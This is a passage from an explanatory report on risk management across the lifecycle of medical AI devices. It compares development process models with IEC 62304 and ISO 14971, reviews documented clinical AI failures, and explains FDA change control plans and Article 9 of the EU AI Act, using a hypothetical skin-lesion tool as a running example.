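This is much closer to the risk management loop that medical device makers follow. However, the risks are still those that affect "the efficiency and success" of the application. Studer and colleagues state twice that they did not design the process for safety-critical or safety-relevant systems, which may need other measures.

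In an example from Studer and colleagues, manual inspection in a factory has a failure rate of 3%. The business criterion for a new model might then be a failure rate below 3%, which the developers translate into an accuracy above 97%. If the makers of the skin-lesion tool copied this criterion, even the program that labels every lesion benign would pass, with 98% accuracy. Studer and colleagues mention that developers might also try to catch more of the faulty items, but in their example this is optional.

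The monitoring phase would need adapting too. Ageing sensors, software updates and changes in the data can make a model worse, and developers can measure the decline directly if they learn the right answers soon after the model makes its predictions. But missed melanomas are discovered late, so the makers of the skin-lesion tool could not rely on this method. They could still compare new photographs with the training set, which would probably reveal a change of camera but not how many melanomas the tool was missing.

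### Nineteen stages, an international standard and quality gates

In *An artificial intelligence life cycle*, De Silva and Alahakoon (2022) draw on more than ten years of projects at their research centre in Australia to divide the work into 19 stages in three phases: design, development and deployment. Before the first stage, an organisation makes a preliminary assessment of privacy, cybersecurity, trust, usability and effects on society, including effects on disadvantaged groups. It can then revisit each risk at every stage and record the severity and probability of the harm in a matrix.

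ISO 14971 uses the same two components of risk. However, dividing the analysis into 19 stages could hide connections between them. In the skin-lesion tool, the shortage of dark-skin photographs arises during data preparation, lowers sensitivity during training and harms patients after deployment. Three people might each record the problem at a different stage and assume that someone else was dealing with it. De Silva and Alahakoon assign the three phases to different specialists, so the handovers between phases would need particular care.

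The international standard *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (ISO/IEC, 2023), usually called ISO/IEC 5338, followed in December 2023. It extends two general standards for systems and software, and consists of 33 processes rather than a sequence of phases. Some processes, such as risk management, run alongside the technical work, while others, such as data engineering and continuous validation, are specific to AI. Software Improvement Group's *ISO 5338 get to know the global standard on AI systems* describes continuous validation as checking a model's performance in use to see whether it is going "stale". Another process covers disposal, which Haakman's team had not yet come across at ING, presumably because the bank's systems were too new.

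ISO/IEC 5338 applies to AI in every industry. Its introduction lists health care as an area where AI can be safety-critical and needs special attention, and refers readers to a separate technical report on safety. A medical manufacturer could use the standard to organise its data work but would still need ISO 14971 for the risks to patients.

*MQG4AI* (Elia, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to connect the development work with those legal and medical requirements. The method uses quality gates, which are checkpoints attached to individual design decisions. At each gate, developers record what they decided, which risk the decision addresses and how they checked it. These records feed into the risk and quality management systems that the AI Act requires. The paper's account of risk management draws on ISO 14971.

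The worked example concerns explanations of a model's output. Developers often use programs called LIME and SHAP to estimate which parts of an input influenced the output. For a photograph of a mole, the result might be a coloured overlay. The risk is that the explanation is unfaithful. For example, the overlay might highlight the mole's ragged edge when the model was responding to a ruler beside it, and a doctor who saw the overlay might trust a wrong answer. At the gate, developers would score how faithful and how stable the explanations are.

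This is more specific than anything in CRISP-DM, and it gives a reviewer something to check. But Elia and colleagues work through only this one risk in detail and call completing the whole template an immense task. They hope other researchers will contribute gates for other decisions.

There are many more variants, including one for medical data. *Symptoms and causes of obstacles in AI-based telemonitoring* (Haas, Hammer and colleagues, 2026) combines five of them into eight phases for a system that monitors patients with heart failure at home.

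### Where the phases fail to line up

A company making the skin-lesion tool would probably have data scientists who think in terms of CRISP-DM's phases and software engineers who follow IEC 62304. The first three columns below are based on a comparison by Studer and colleagues, and the last shows the closest parts of IEC 62304.

| CRISP-DM | Microsoft's nine stages | CRISP-ML(Q) | Closest part of IEC 62304 |
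|---|---|---|---|
| Business understanding | Model requirements | Business and data understanding | Software requirements |
| Data understanding | Data collection | Business and data understanding | None |
| Data preparation | Cleaning, labelling, feature engineering | Data preparation | None |
| Modelling | Training | Modelling | Architecture, detailed design and coding, but only loosely |
| Evaluation | Evaluation | Evaluation | Unit, integration and system tests |
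| Deployment | Deployment | Deployment | Software release |
| A plan only | Monitoring | Monitoring and maintenance | Maintenance and problem resolution |

The two empty cells mark the most serious mismatch. Shearer estimates that data understanding and data preparation take at least 70% of the effort in a data mining project. IEC 62304 has no process for either. In the skin-lesion tool, the decision to drop photographs without a biopsy may affect patients more than any of the code does, but the standard would not require a design document or a unit test for it.

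Later tests may also miss such a mistake. If the developers take their test photographs from the same archive, the test set will also lack ordinary moles, and the measured specificity will not apply to general practice. A system test can miss a mistake in the written requirements for a similar reason.

Documentation can fill part of the gap. Haakman and colleagues found that important decisions about a model can't be understood from its code, which is mainly what auditors of ordinary software look at. ING's teams therefore wrote these decisions down and had colleagues review them. The maker of the skin-lesion tool could record and review its data decisions in the same way and link each one to a hazard in the risk management file, just as it links the blur control to a requirement and a test.

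The row for modelling also obscures a difference between changing a rule in code and retraining a model. A programmer who changes the sharpness threshold from 0.60 to 0.50 can work out which photographs the change affects, but retraining the melanoma model may change its answer for any photograph. IEC 62304 requires the manufacturer to repeat the activities that a change affects, which after retraining could mean repeating every test of the model's performance.

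Even where the phases match, the two groups may use the same word differently. "Validation" is the most troublesome example. Suppose the developers train 20 versions of the melanoma model and compare them on one set of photographs, which data scientists call the validation set. They keep the best version, which has a sensitivity of 97%. That figure is probably too high, because the version may have come first partly by luck. The developers then try it once on photographs they have not used before, the test set, and its sensitivity is 95%.

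A software engineer would not call either result validation, because in software engineering the word means gaining confidence that a system can do its intended job. The engineer would want to see general practitioners using the tool on real patients. The practitioners' photographs may be worse than those in the archive, and sensitivity might turn out to be 90%. The three sensitivity figures correspond to 6, 10 and 20 missed melanomas a year. If the risk management file says only that "validation showed 97% sensitivity", a reader with a software background could easily assume that the tool will achieve 97% with real patients.

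## Clinical AI failures and the phase where each began, from 2018

From 2018 onwards, researchers published studies of medical AI models that had done well in tests but had serious faults. The faults arose in different phases, from the choice of what to predict to months of routine use. In several cases the original test could not have revealed the fault, because it relied on the same assumption or the same kind of data as the model.

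### Requirements: costs in place of illness

US health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used one and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. They calculated that correcting this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who got help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

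The fault lay in the developers' choice to predict future health care costs as a stand-in for illness. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them. Suppose two patients have equally severe diabetes. One sees specialists regularly and costs $9,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $5,000. An algorithm that predicts both costs perfectly will still rank the first patient as needier.

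The developers could have caught the problem in the requirements phase by asking which patients might be ill yet cost little. Obermeyer and colleagues found it by comparing the scores with the patients' actual health. Neither a more accurate model nor a larger test of predicted against actual costs would have solved it.

The remedy is a better target, which can be difficult to choose. The makers of the skin-lesion tool might train it to predict which moles doctors had biopsied, since every archive records that. Patients whose doctors rarely order biopsies would then seem to have healthy skin.

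### Data: the hospital in place of the disease

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. They had 158,323 images from three US sources. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, compared with 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from an Indiana network.

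The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen image with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. The network trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

Much of the pooled model's AUC on the combined images came from telling the hospitals apart. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the pneumonia images in the pooled collection but only about 20% of the others. Zech and colleagues showed that ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network could also recognise an image's source almost perfectly, correctly identifying 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images. Recognising the hospital is little help when all the images come from one place, and when the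 team tested the pooled model on each hospital separately, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

The team then confirmed the explanation by drawing new training sets of 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals and varying only how common pneumonia was at each. When the rates were equal, the model did about as well in Indiana as on the pooled test. When one hospital had roughly ten times the rate of the other, the pooled result improved but the Indiana result did not.

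The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia. Networks trained on images from a single hospital did not do significantly worse in Indiana than at that hospital. The hospitals also labelled their images differently, which may explain part of the gap. The screening task was simulated, so the study can't show how many patients such a model would harm.

A table of pneumonia rates by hospital, made in the data understanding phase, would have warned developers early. Some developers now break down their results by site and by machine. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 women from five British screening services. It would have recalled 6.3% of women for further tests when their images came from an older Hologic machine,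 and 10.9% when they came from a newer one. Only 4,692 women had images from the newer machine, so the overall result would have hidden the difference.

### Validation: the Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic patient records, released a model that estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Several research groups, including a team led by Andrew Wong in 2021, then tested it on other patients. The AUC in these outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

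*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the results were poor partly because the model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the score could rise after the doctor had acted. Such a prediction can count as correct in a test but be of no use on the ward. The fault began in the model's design, but a hospital could have caught it in validation by running the model on its own past patients and checking whether the alerts came before the doctors' orders.

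Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as locally trained and based on a standard clinical definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues evaluated it on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays in four US health systems. The new version triggered the alerts while the old one ran silently, so the team could compare them on the same patients. The old version had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84, and the new one did better in all four systems.

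| Health system | AUC of new version | Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The thresholds differ so much that no hospital could safely copy another's. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The model is unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, these exclusions (last column) made up almost a third of all sepsis cases.

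False alarms also remained common. Staff handled 21 to 35 alerts for every case caught of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours. Real accuracy may be somewhat lower than the table shows, because the alerts could have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. The team would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts. The study did not measure whether the new version saved lives.

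By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### Deployment: eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retina specialists. Nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to a specialist, who may take up to ten weeks to reply. Google developed a tool that could give an answer in under ten minutes. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) reports an earlier test of the algorithm on 25,326 images from the Thai screening programme. All the images were "gradable", meaning clear enough to assess.

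Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used the tool. Nurses often worked in poor light and photographed dozens of patients an hour. MIT Technology Review reported in *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* that the tool rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. The tool also needed the internet, and one nurse said a slow connection had limited the clinic to ten patients in its first two hours.

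The rejections were a risk control, since a blurred image could hide disease, and they worked as designed. The skin-lesion tool's sharpness check is a similar control. If the check rejected a fifth of the tool's 10,000 photographs and the practice sent all those patients to a dermatologist, 2,000 people would be referred because of a bad picture. The tool would refer about 1,720 of the other 8,000, so total referrals would rise from 2,150 to 3,720.

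Google's team could have anticipated part of the problem by counting the ungradable images in ordinary clinics before the launch. It would have discovered the slow connections only on site. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the researchers changed the procedure during the study so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable images together with the patient's records, instead of automatically referring every patient with such images.

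The tool was accurate in the clinics. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The tool detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked each image as a safeguard. Specificity was almost the same for both. Google reports that the tool has since supported more than 600,000 screenings.

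A silent trial, in which the system runs on real patients but nobody acts on its output, can catch some deployment problems before they affect anyone. Kelly and colleagues ran one on 9,266 cases at 12 London breast screening sites, using a threshold they had chosen with images from 2016. In about the first two weeks, the system would have recalled 11.3% of the women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After the team raised the threshold, the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

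The AUC was 0.98 in both the older data and the London trial. Because the AUC does not depend on the threshold, a model can rank patients equally well in both settings and still recall too many of them in one. A hospital that checked only the AUC before going live would have missed the excess recalls.

### Maintenance: a veterans' risk score during the pandemic

The US Veterans Health Administration (VA) scores more than 5 million veterans in primary care on their risk of being admitted to hospital or dying within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the scores for each year from 2016 to 2020 with the same formula and compared them with what happened to the patients. They treated the top 10% of scores as high risk.

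The share of flagged veterans who were admitted or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which meant about 18,288 additional false positives by the last year. The share did not decline significantly between 2016 and 2018, so most of the change came with the COVID-19 pandemic.

The score had hardly become worse at identifying veterans who would be admitted or die, flagging about 48% of them both at the start and at the end. But the proportion of all veterans who were admitted or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, while the VA still flagged one veteran in ten, so a larger share of the flags was wrong. Even if the score had caught exactly the same proportion of cases as in the first year, the share of correct flags would have fallen to about 14.4%.

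This would also explain why removing inputs did not help. Kolla and colleagues identified 19 inputs whose values had shifted markedly, such as office visits and telephone consultations. They retrained the model without the inputs they associated with drift, and its performance declined just as much. Because admissions, like costs, depend on access to care, some of the "false positives" may also have been seriously ill people who stayed away from hospitals during the pandemic.

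The damage was mostly administrative. Several VA offices track how many very ill veterans receive palliative care by using the high-risk group, which now included more people who were less ill. The VA could detect the change during maintenance because it learns the outcome within three months. Kolla and colleagues recommend regular monitoring and updating.

### Long-term use: doctors who get used to the tool

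An AI tool can also change how the doctors who use it work. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres used it on some days and not on others, so the researchers could see how doctors worked without it.

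In the three months before AI was introduced, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of their colonoscopies (226 of 795). In the three months afterwards, the rate in colonoscopies they did without AI was 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and were less attentive without it.

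Other explanations are possible. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed up appointments, and the centres took many more patients from their waiting lists. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways. In the same months, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the colonoscopies they did with AI. This rate was also lower than before AI was introduced, although the difference may be due to chance. A loss of attention only on days without AI would not explain a lower rate on days with it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, also lists changes in the mix of patients and seasonal variation as possible explanations.

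A Norwegian trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, had a different result. In the trial, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
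|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. But some of the inexperienced doctors did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, one of them only 14, and the study did not count smaller growths. The two studies also tested different situations. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. Even a temporary loss could affect patients examined on the day the system breaks down, a situation closer to the one in the Polish study.

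A hospital can detect such an effect only if it measures how well its doctors work unaided before it introduces a tool. The effect could matter even while the tool is working. In the skin-lesion example, the tool wrongly clears ten melanomas a year, and doctors refer two of those patients anyway. If the doctors came to trust the tool completely, all ten patients would go home instead of eight, and the risk would rise by a quarter without any change to the software.

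### How common such failures are

These cases can't provide a failure rate, which would require a list of all clinical AI systems in use and a comparable test of each. Researchers tend to study systems that are widely used or whose data they can get. They may also find surprising failures easier to publish than uneventful successes, which would make failures look too common. However, a hospital that never tests its model will not discover a failure. Recall and adverse-event records cover more products, but they also depend on somebody noticing the problem.

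The answer also depends on what one counts. Hundreds of hospitals used the first Epic model, but a count of faulty products would give it the same weight as a model that a single clinic had tried for a month.

Most of the studies measured hazards or hazardous situations, such as wrong scores and overlooked growths, and none counted injured patients. Hazards and actual harm can differ greatly. In the Polish study, the number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy was practically the same before and after AI was introduced, and these are the adenomas most likely to become cancer.

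All of these systems return a score, a category or a mark on an image. A chatbot that answers patients' questions in free text can fail in other ways, and these cases are of little use for estimating how often.

A single well-documented case is still enough reason for a manufacturer to add a hazard to its list. After the pneumonia study, the makers of the skin-lesion tool would have good reason to check how many of their melanoma photographs came from each clinic. They would have to estimate the probability of the problem from their own photographs and patients, not from that study.

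## US and international regulators turn to the whole product life, from 2019

Manufacturers can retrain a model on new data to improve it after release or adapt it to new equipment. US device rules made such updates awkward. The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). A manufacturer that wants to change the device later generally has to apply again.

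### Approval for a product that keeps changing

The FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a discussion paper from April 2019, sets out the problem posed by adaptive algorithms, which change as they learn from use. The AI devices the agency had authorised by then were typically "locked", meaning the same input always produced the same output. With an adaptive algorithm, the same photograph of a mole might get "refer" in March and "no referral needed" in June.

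Locked models raise a similar difficulty if their makers retrain them by hand. Under the FDA's existing rules for software changes, most retraining on new data would have needed another review. A company that wanted to update the skin-lesion tool four times a year might have had to file four applications. It might then have delayed improvements so it could submit them together, leaving doctors with an older model in the meantime.

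The FDA proposed to oversee such software throughout its "total product lifecycle", from development to performance in use. Manufacturers would need a sound quality system and would have to follow good machine learning practice. The FDA would review the device before sale, along with a plan for later changes if the manufacturer chose to submit one. Manufacturers would then monitor the device, manage the risks of each change, and report to users and the FDA on how well the device worked in practice.

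How closely the FDA looked at a product would depend partly on its risk. The paper uses four risk categories from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators. The category depends on how serious the patient's condition is and on whether the software informs a decision, drives it or makes the diagnosis itself. These criteria leave room for judgement. The FDA rates a hypothetical app that helps dermatologists assess skin lesions as driving decisions in a "serious" situation, which puts it in the second-lowest category. Elsewhere in the paper, the agency calls diagnosing melanoma a "critical" situation, which would move the app up a category.

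### Good machine learning practice

In 2019 the FDA gave only a short list of examples of good machine learning practice. It wanted developers to use data that were relevant to the clinical problem, collected consistently and matched to the intended use. They were also to keep training, tuning and test data separate and make the output clear to users.

In 2021 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten guiding principles for the whole machine learning lifecycle. The device security firm Blue Goat Cyber lists them among the foundations of later FDA guidance, and the IMDRF issued an international version in January 2025. Under the principles, the patients in a dataset should represent those who will use the device, and the test data should be independent of the training data. Developers should also assess how well the clinician and the software perform together, test under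 clinically relevant conditions, and monitor models after release.

A developer who had followed these principles might have caught several of the failures that researchers reported from 2018 onwards. Testing under clinically relevant conditions, for instance, would have meant trying the Thai eye-screening tool on photographs that nurses took in poor light. But the principles don't set thresholds, so the makers of the skin-lesion tool would still have to decide how many photographs of dark skin make a dataset representative.

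### Machine learning hazards for the risk file

ISO 14971 was not written with machine learning in mind. The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a US standards body, published a guide to applying the standard to machine learning, first as a consensus report in 2022 and then as a technical report, TIR 34971, in 2023. The guide keeps the steps of ISO 14971 and helps manufacturers work out what each should cover, especially by pointing them to hazards they might otherwise overlook.

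Some of these hazards come from the data, such as wrong labels, missing cases and bias against a group of patients. Others concern privacy and security. For example, an attacker could make the skin-lesion tool miss melanomas by altering its training photographs. Another hazard is that doctors may trust the tool too much. The guide also covers systems that keep learning after release, which can drift from the version the manufacturer tested.

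In January 2025 the FDA brought much of this together in draft guidance on lifecycle management for AI-enabled devices. Blue Goat Cyber notes that the draft's approach to risk management builds on ISO 14971 and the AAMI guidance. In the draft, the FDA also asks manufacturers to consider the risk that users lack information or misunderstand it. For example, a doctor might take "no referral needed" to mean that a lesion is certainly harmless. The manufacturer would include that misunderstanding in the risk assessment and test whether a clearer message prevents it.

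The draft was still not final in October 2026. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put it on the agency's second-tier list. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that it moved to the top tier for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. Draft guidance on generative AI is also a top priority for that year. In June, the Congressional Research Service found no sign that the FDA had authorised any generative AI device. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate such devices.

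### The three parts of a change plan

The optional plan from the 2019 paper became the predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The FDA had warned that it might need new legal powers, and in December 2022 Congress passed a law on such plans. If the FDA authorises a plan together with a device, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application.

In December 2024, the FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2024). It explains in detail the three parts of a plan, which describe the changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely effects. The August 2025 edition keeps these parts (FDA, 2025) and includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs an application, according to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*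 (2025).

In the first part, the description of modifications, the manufacturer lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance it should achieve. The manufacturer also states how often updates will occur, whether software or people will make them, and whether every customer will get the same version. The FDA recommends limiting the plan to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Suitable changes include retraining to improve accuracy and adding new sources of the same kind of input, such as another make of scanner.

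The second part, the modification protocol, covers four areas:

- Data management includes how the manufacturer will collect new data, establish the correct diagnoses and keep the test data away from the developers.
- Retraining covers which parts of the model may change and what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or signs of drift.
- Performance evaluation sets out the tests, the statistics and the results that the new version must achieve.
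- Update procedures cover how the manufacturer will release the new version, inform users, revise the labelling and monitor the device afterwards.

Test data should generally come from several sites that did not supply the training data. This would help expose a model that had learned to identify the hospital rather than detect pneumonia. The FDA uses the term "tuning data" for what data scientists often call the validation set, which avoids one source of confusion.

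The third part is the impact assessment. For each change, the manufacturer compares the modified device with the unmodified one, discusses the benefits and risks, including bias, and explains how the tests in the protocol keep the risks under control. It must also consider how one change affects another and the combined effect of making them all. This resembles the judgement of overall residual risk in ISO 14971.

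### A new camera for the skin-lesion tool

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer has tested a skin-lesion program with a single camera and wants to extend it to other phones and tablets. The manufacturer could write a similar plan. All the details in this plan are invented.

| Part of the plan | Entry for the skin-lesion tool |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain the melanoma model for other phones with a colour camera of at least 12 megapixels. The users, the patients and the two possible answers stay the same. |
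| Protocol: data management | Collect training photographs at six clinics and test photographs at four others. Confirm each diagnosis by biopsy or a year of follow-up. |
| Protocol: retraining | Change only the melanoma model and leave the sharpness module alone. |
| Protocol: performance evaluation | Test on 400 melanomas and 2,000 harmless lesions from the new phone. Require at least 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity. On photographs from the old phone, allow a loss of at most one percentage point compared with the original version. |
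| Protocol: update procedures | Inform the practices, revise the label, monitor referral rates and complaints, and keep the old version ready. |
| Impact assessment | More practices could use the tool. But the retrained model may miss melanomas that it used to catch, and a phone that sharpens pictures automatically may get blurred ones past the sharpness check. |

Suppose a new phone meets the camera specification. The developers retrain the model, and it catches 384 of the 400 melanomas (96%) and clears 1,620 of the 2,000 harmless lesions (81%). Its results on photographs from the old phone are unchanged. The manufacturer records the tests, updates the label, tells the practices and releases the new version without asking the FDA again.

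The manufacturer then tries a thermographic camera, which measures heat. Even if the model detected 98% of melanomas with it, this change would need a new application, because the plan covers only colour cameras. The FDA has never considered the risks of heat images, which might look different if the patient had just been running. The FDA itself uses a thermographic camera as an example of a change outside the plan. Another example is a version for patients to use themselves, since no doctor would then look at the mole.

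A manufacturer can also violate the plan while making a change the plan allows. Suppose the clinics can't supply enough biopsies, so the manufacturer relies on three dermatologists' opinions instead. This changes the method for establishing the correct diagnosis, so the manufacturer would probably need a new application even if the model passed. If the manufacturer follows the protocol but the model detects only 372 of the 400 melanomas (93%), the manufacturer must record the failure and not release the new version.

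### Whether advance approval weakens scrutiny

The objection to these plans is that the FDA approves a change before anyone knows how it will turn out. The manufacturer collects the data, runs the test and decides whether the new version has passed. The FDA doesn't see the result before patients are exposed to the new version. Any later application from the manufacturer should summarize the changes, but the FDA does not intend to review their adequacy again.

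An outside reviewer might notice that a model that passes overall performs poorly on one group of patients. In the camera example, the retrained model missed 16 of the 400 melanomas in the test set. If only 20 of the 400 were on dark skin and the model missed six of those, it would still pass despite missing 30% of melanomas on dark skin.

The manufacturer may also repeat a failed test if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. This gives it some discretion, and a company that has already spent a year on an update has a motive to find such a cause.

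The FDA still examines each change, but it reviews the data requirements, the test and the pass mark before the manufacturer has any results, so the company can't lower its standards after a disappointing one. The FDA can insist on a separate pass mark for dark skin, and in its guidance it asks manufacturers which groups of patients they need to evaluate separately. But a separate pass mark would be of little use if the test included only 20 melanomas on dark skin. Missing six of 20 is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 15% to 52%, so the plan would also have to require more photographs.

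The guidance also limits gradual decline. If the manufacturer compared each version only with the previous one and allowed a loss of one percentage point each time, five updates could lower sensitivity from 95% to 90%. The tool would miss 20 melanomas a year instead of 10, even though every update had passed. The FDA therefore wants manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original and the previous version.

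A similar rule applies to new products. The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most of them through the 510(k) procedure, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version that the FDA reviewed. Changes that the FDA has not reviewed individually therefore don't lower the standard for the next product.

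If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device generally becomes legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can have it seized or seek a court order. These powers deter deliberate violations, provided that someone discovers them.

The FDA has also become more cautious about what a plan may cover. In 2019 it suggested that a plan might extend a device to a new group of patients. The 2024 guidance requires changes to stay within the intended use, and the FDA considers most changes to the approved patients or conditions too hard to judge in advance. This makes the reply more convincing, because a test on stored photographs can show fairly well whether a model works with a similar phone but much less about how the tool will affect a new group of patients.

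Even a well-designed test can't replace monitoring. In 2019 the FDA expected manufacturers to send it periodic reports of their updates and performance figures. Under the 2024 guidance, manufacturers describe how they will monitor the device, which "may include" measuring its performance in real use. For the skin-lesion tool, this monitoring would have to include following up some of the patients it cleared.

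The Congressional Research Service reports that some groups want the FDA to have new powers to monitor AI devices after release, while others consider its existing powers adequate. Congress has ordered the FDA to assess whether it needs more.

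## The EU makes lifecycle risk management a legal duty, from 2021

A change plan is optional in the United States, but two EU laws make risk management throughout a product's life compulsory. The MDR took effect on 26 May 2021. Five weeks earlier, the European Commission had proposed the AI Act, whose Article 9 described a risk management system much like the MDR's. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but Article 9 does not apply to medical devices yet.

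### Article 9, paragraph by paragraph

The European Commission's *Article 9* gives the text as it has stood since July 2026, in ten paragraphs. The first requires a risk management system for every high-risk AI system, which the provider must put into practice, document and maintain. The second repeats the MDR's phrase "continuous iterative process", requires regular reviews and sets out four steps:

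1. Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. Evaluate other risks that come to light through monitoring after sale.
4. Adopt measures against the risks from the first step.

Read literally, the fourth step leaves out misuse. If patients borrowed the skin-lesion tool to check their own moles, the maker would have to evaluate that risk but not reduce it. Paragraph 5 supports the opposite reading, because it requires providers to eliminate or reduce the risks they have found under all of paragraph 2. A cautious manufacturer would follow paragraph 5, since the MDR requires manufacturers to control the risks of misuse anyway.

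Paragraph 3 limits the task to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or adequate technical information. The 2021 proposal had no such limit. Suppose the local dermatology clinic has a five-month waiting list. The maker of the tool can't hire dermatologists, so the waiting list itself falls outside Article 9. But the tool could mark the most suspicious lesions as urgent, so the maker would probably still have to consider the risk that a melanoma patient waits five months. The limit is likely to exclude few risks to patients entirely, because it covers risks that the maker can reduce through warnings as well as design.

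Paragraph 4 covers how the Act's requirements affect one another. If the tool stores every photograph so that investigators can reconstruct an error, it also accumulates 10,000 pictures a year that someone could steal. The provider therefore has to consider traceability and security together.

Under paragraph 5, the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must both be acceptable. The Act doesn't define an acceptable level, so the provider judges this first, and a notified body may disagree. Controls follow almost the same order as in the MDR, with design first, then protective measures, then information and training. The provider must also consider what it can expect the deployer to know. For example, a dermatologist knows that some melanomas have no dark pigment, but a newly qualified general practitioner may not, so the same tool might need a stronger warning in general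 practice.

Under paragraphs 6 to 8, the provider must test the system to find the most suitable measures and to check that it performs consistently and meets the Act's requirements. The provider can test at any time during development but must do so before sale, and the tests must be run against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds".

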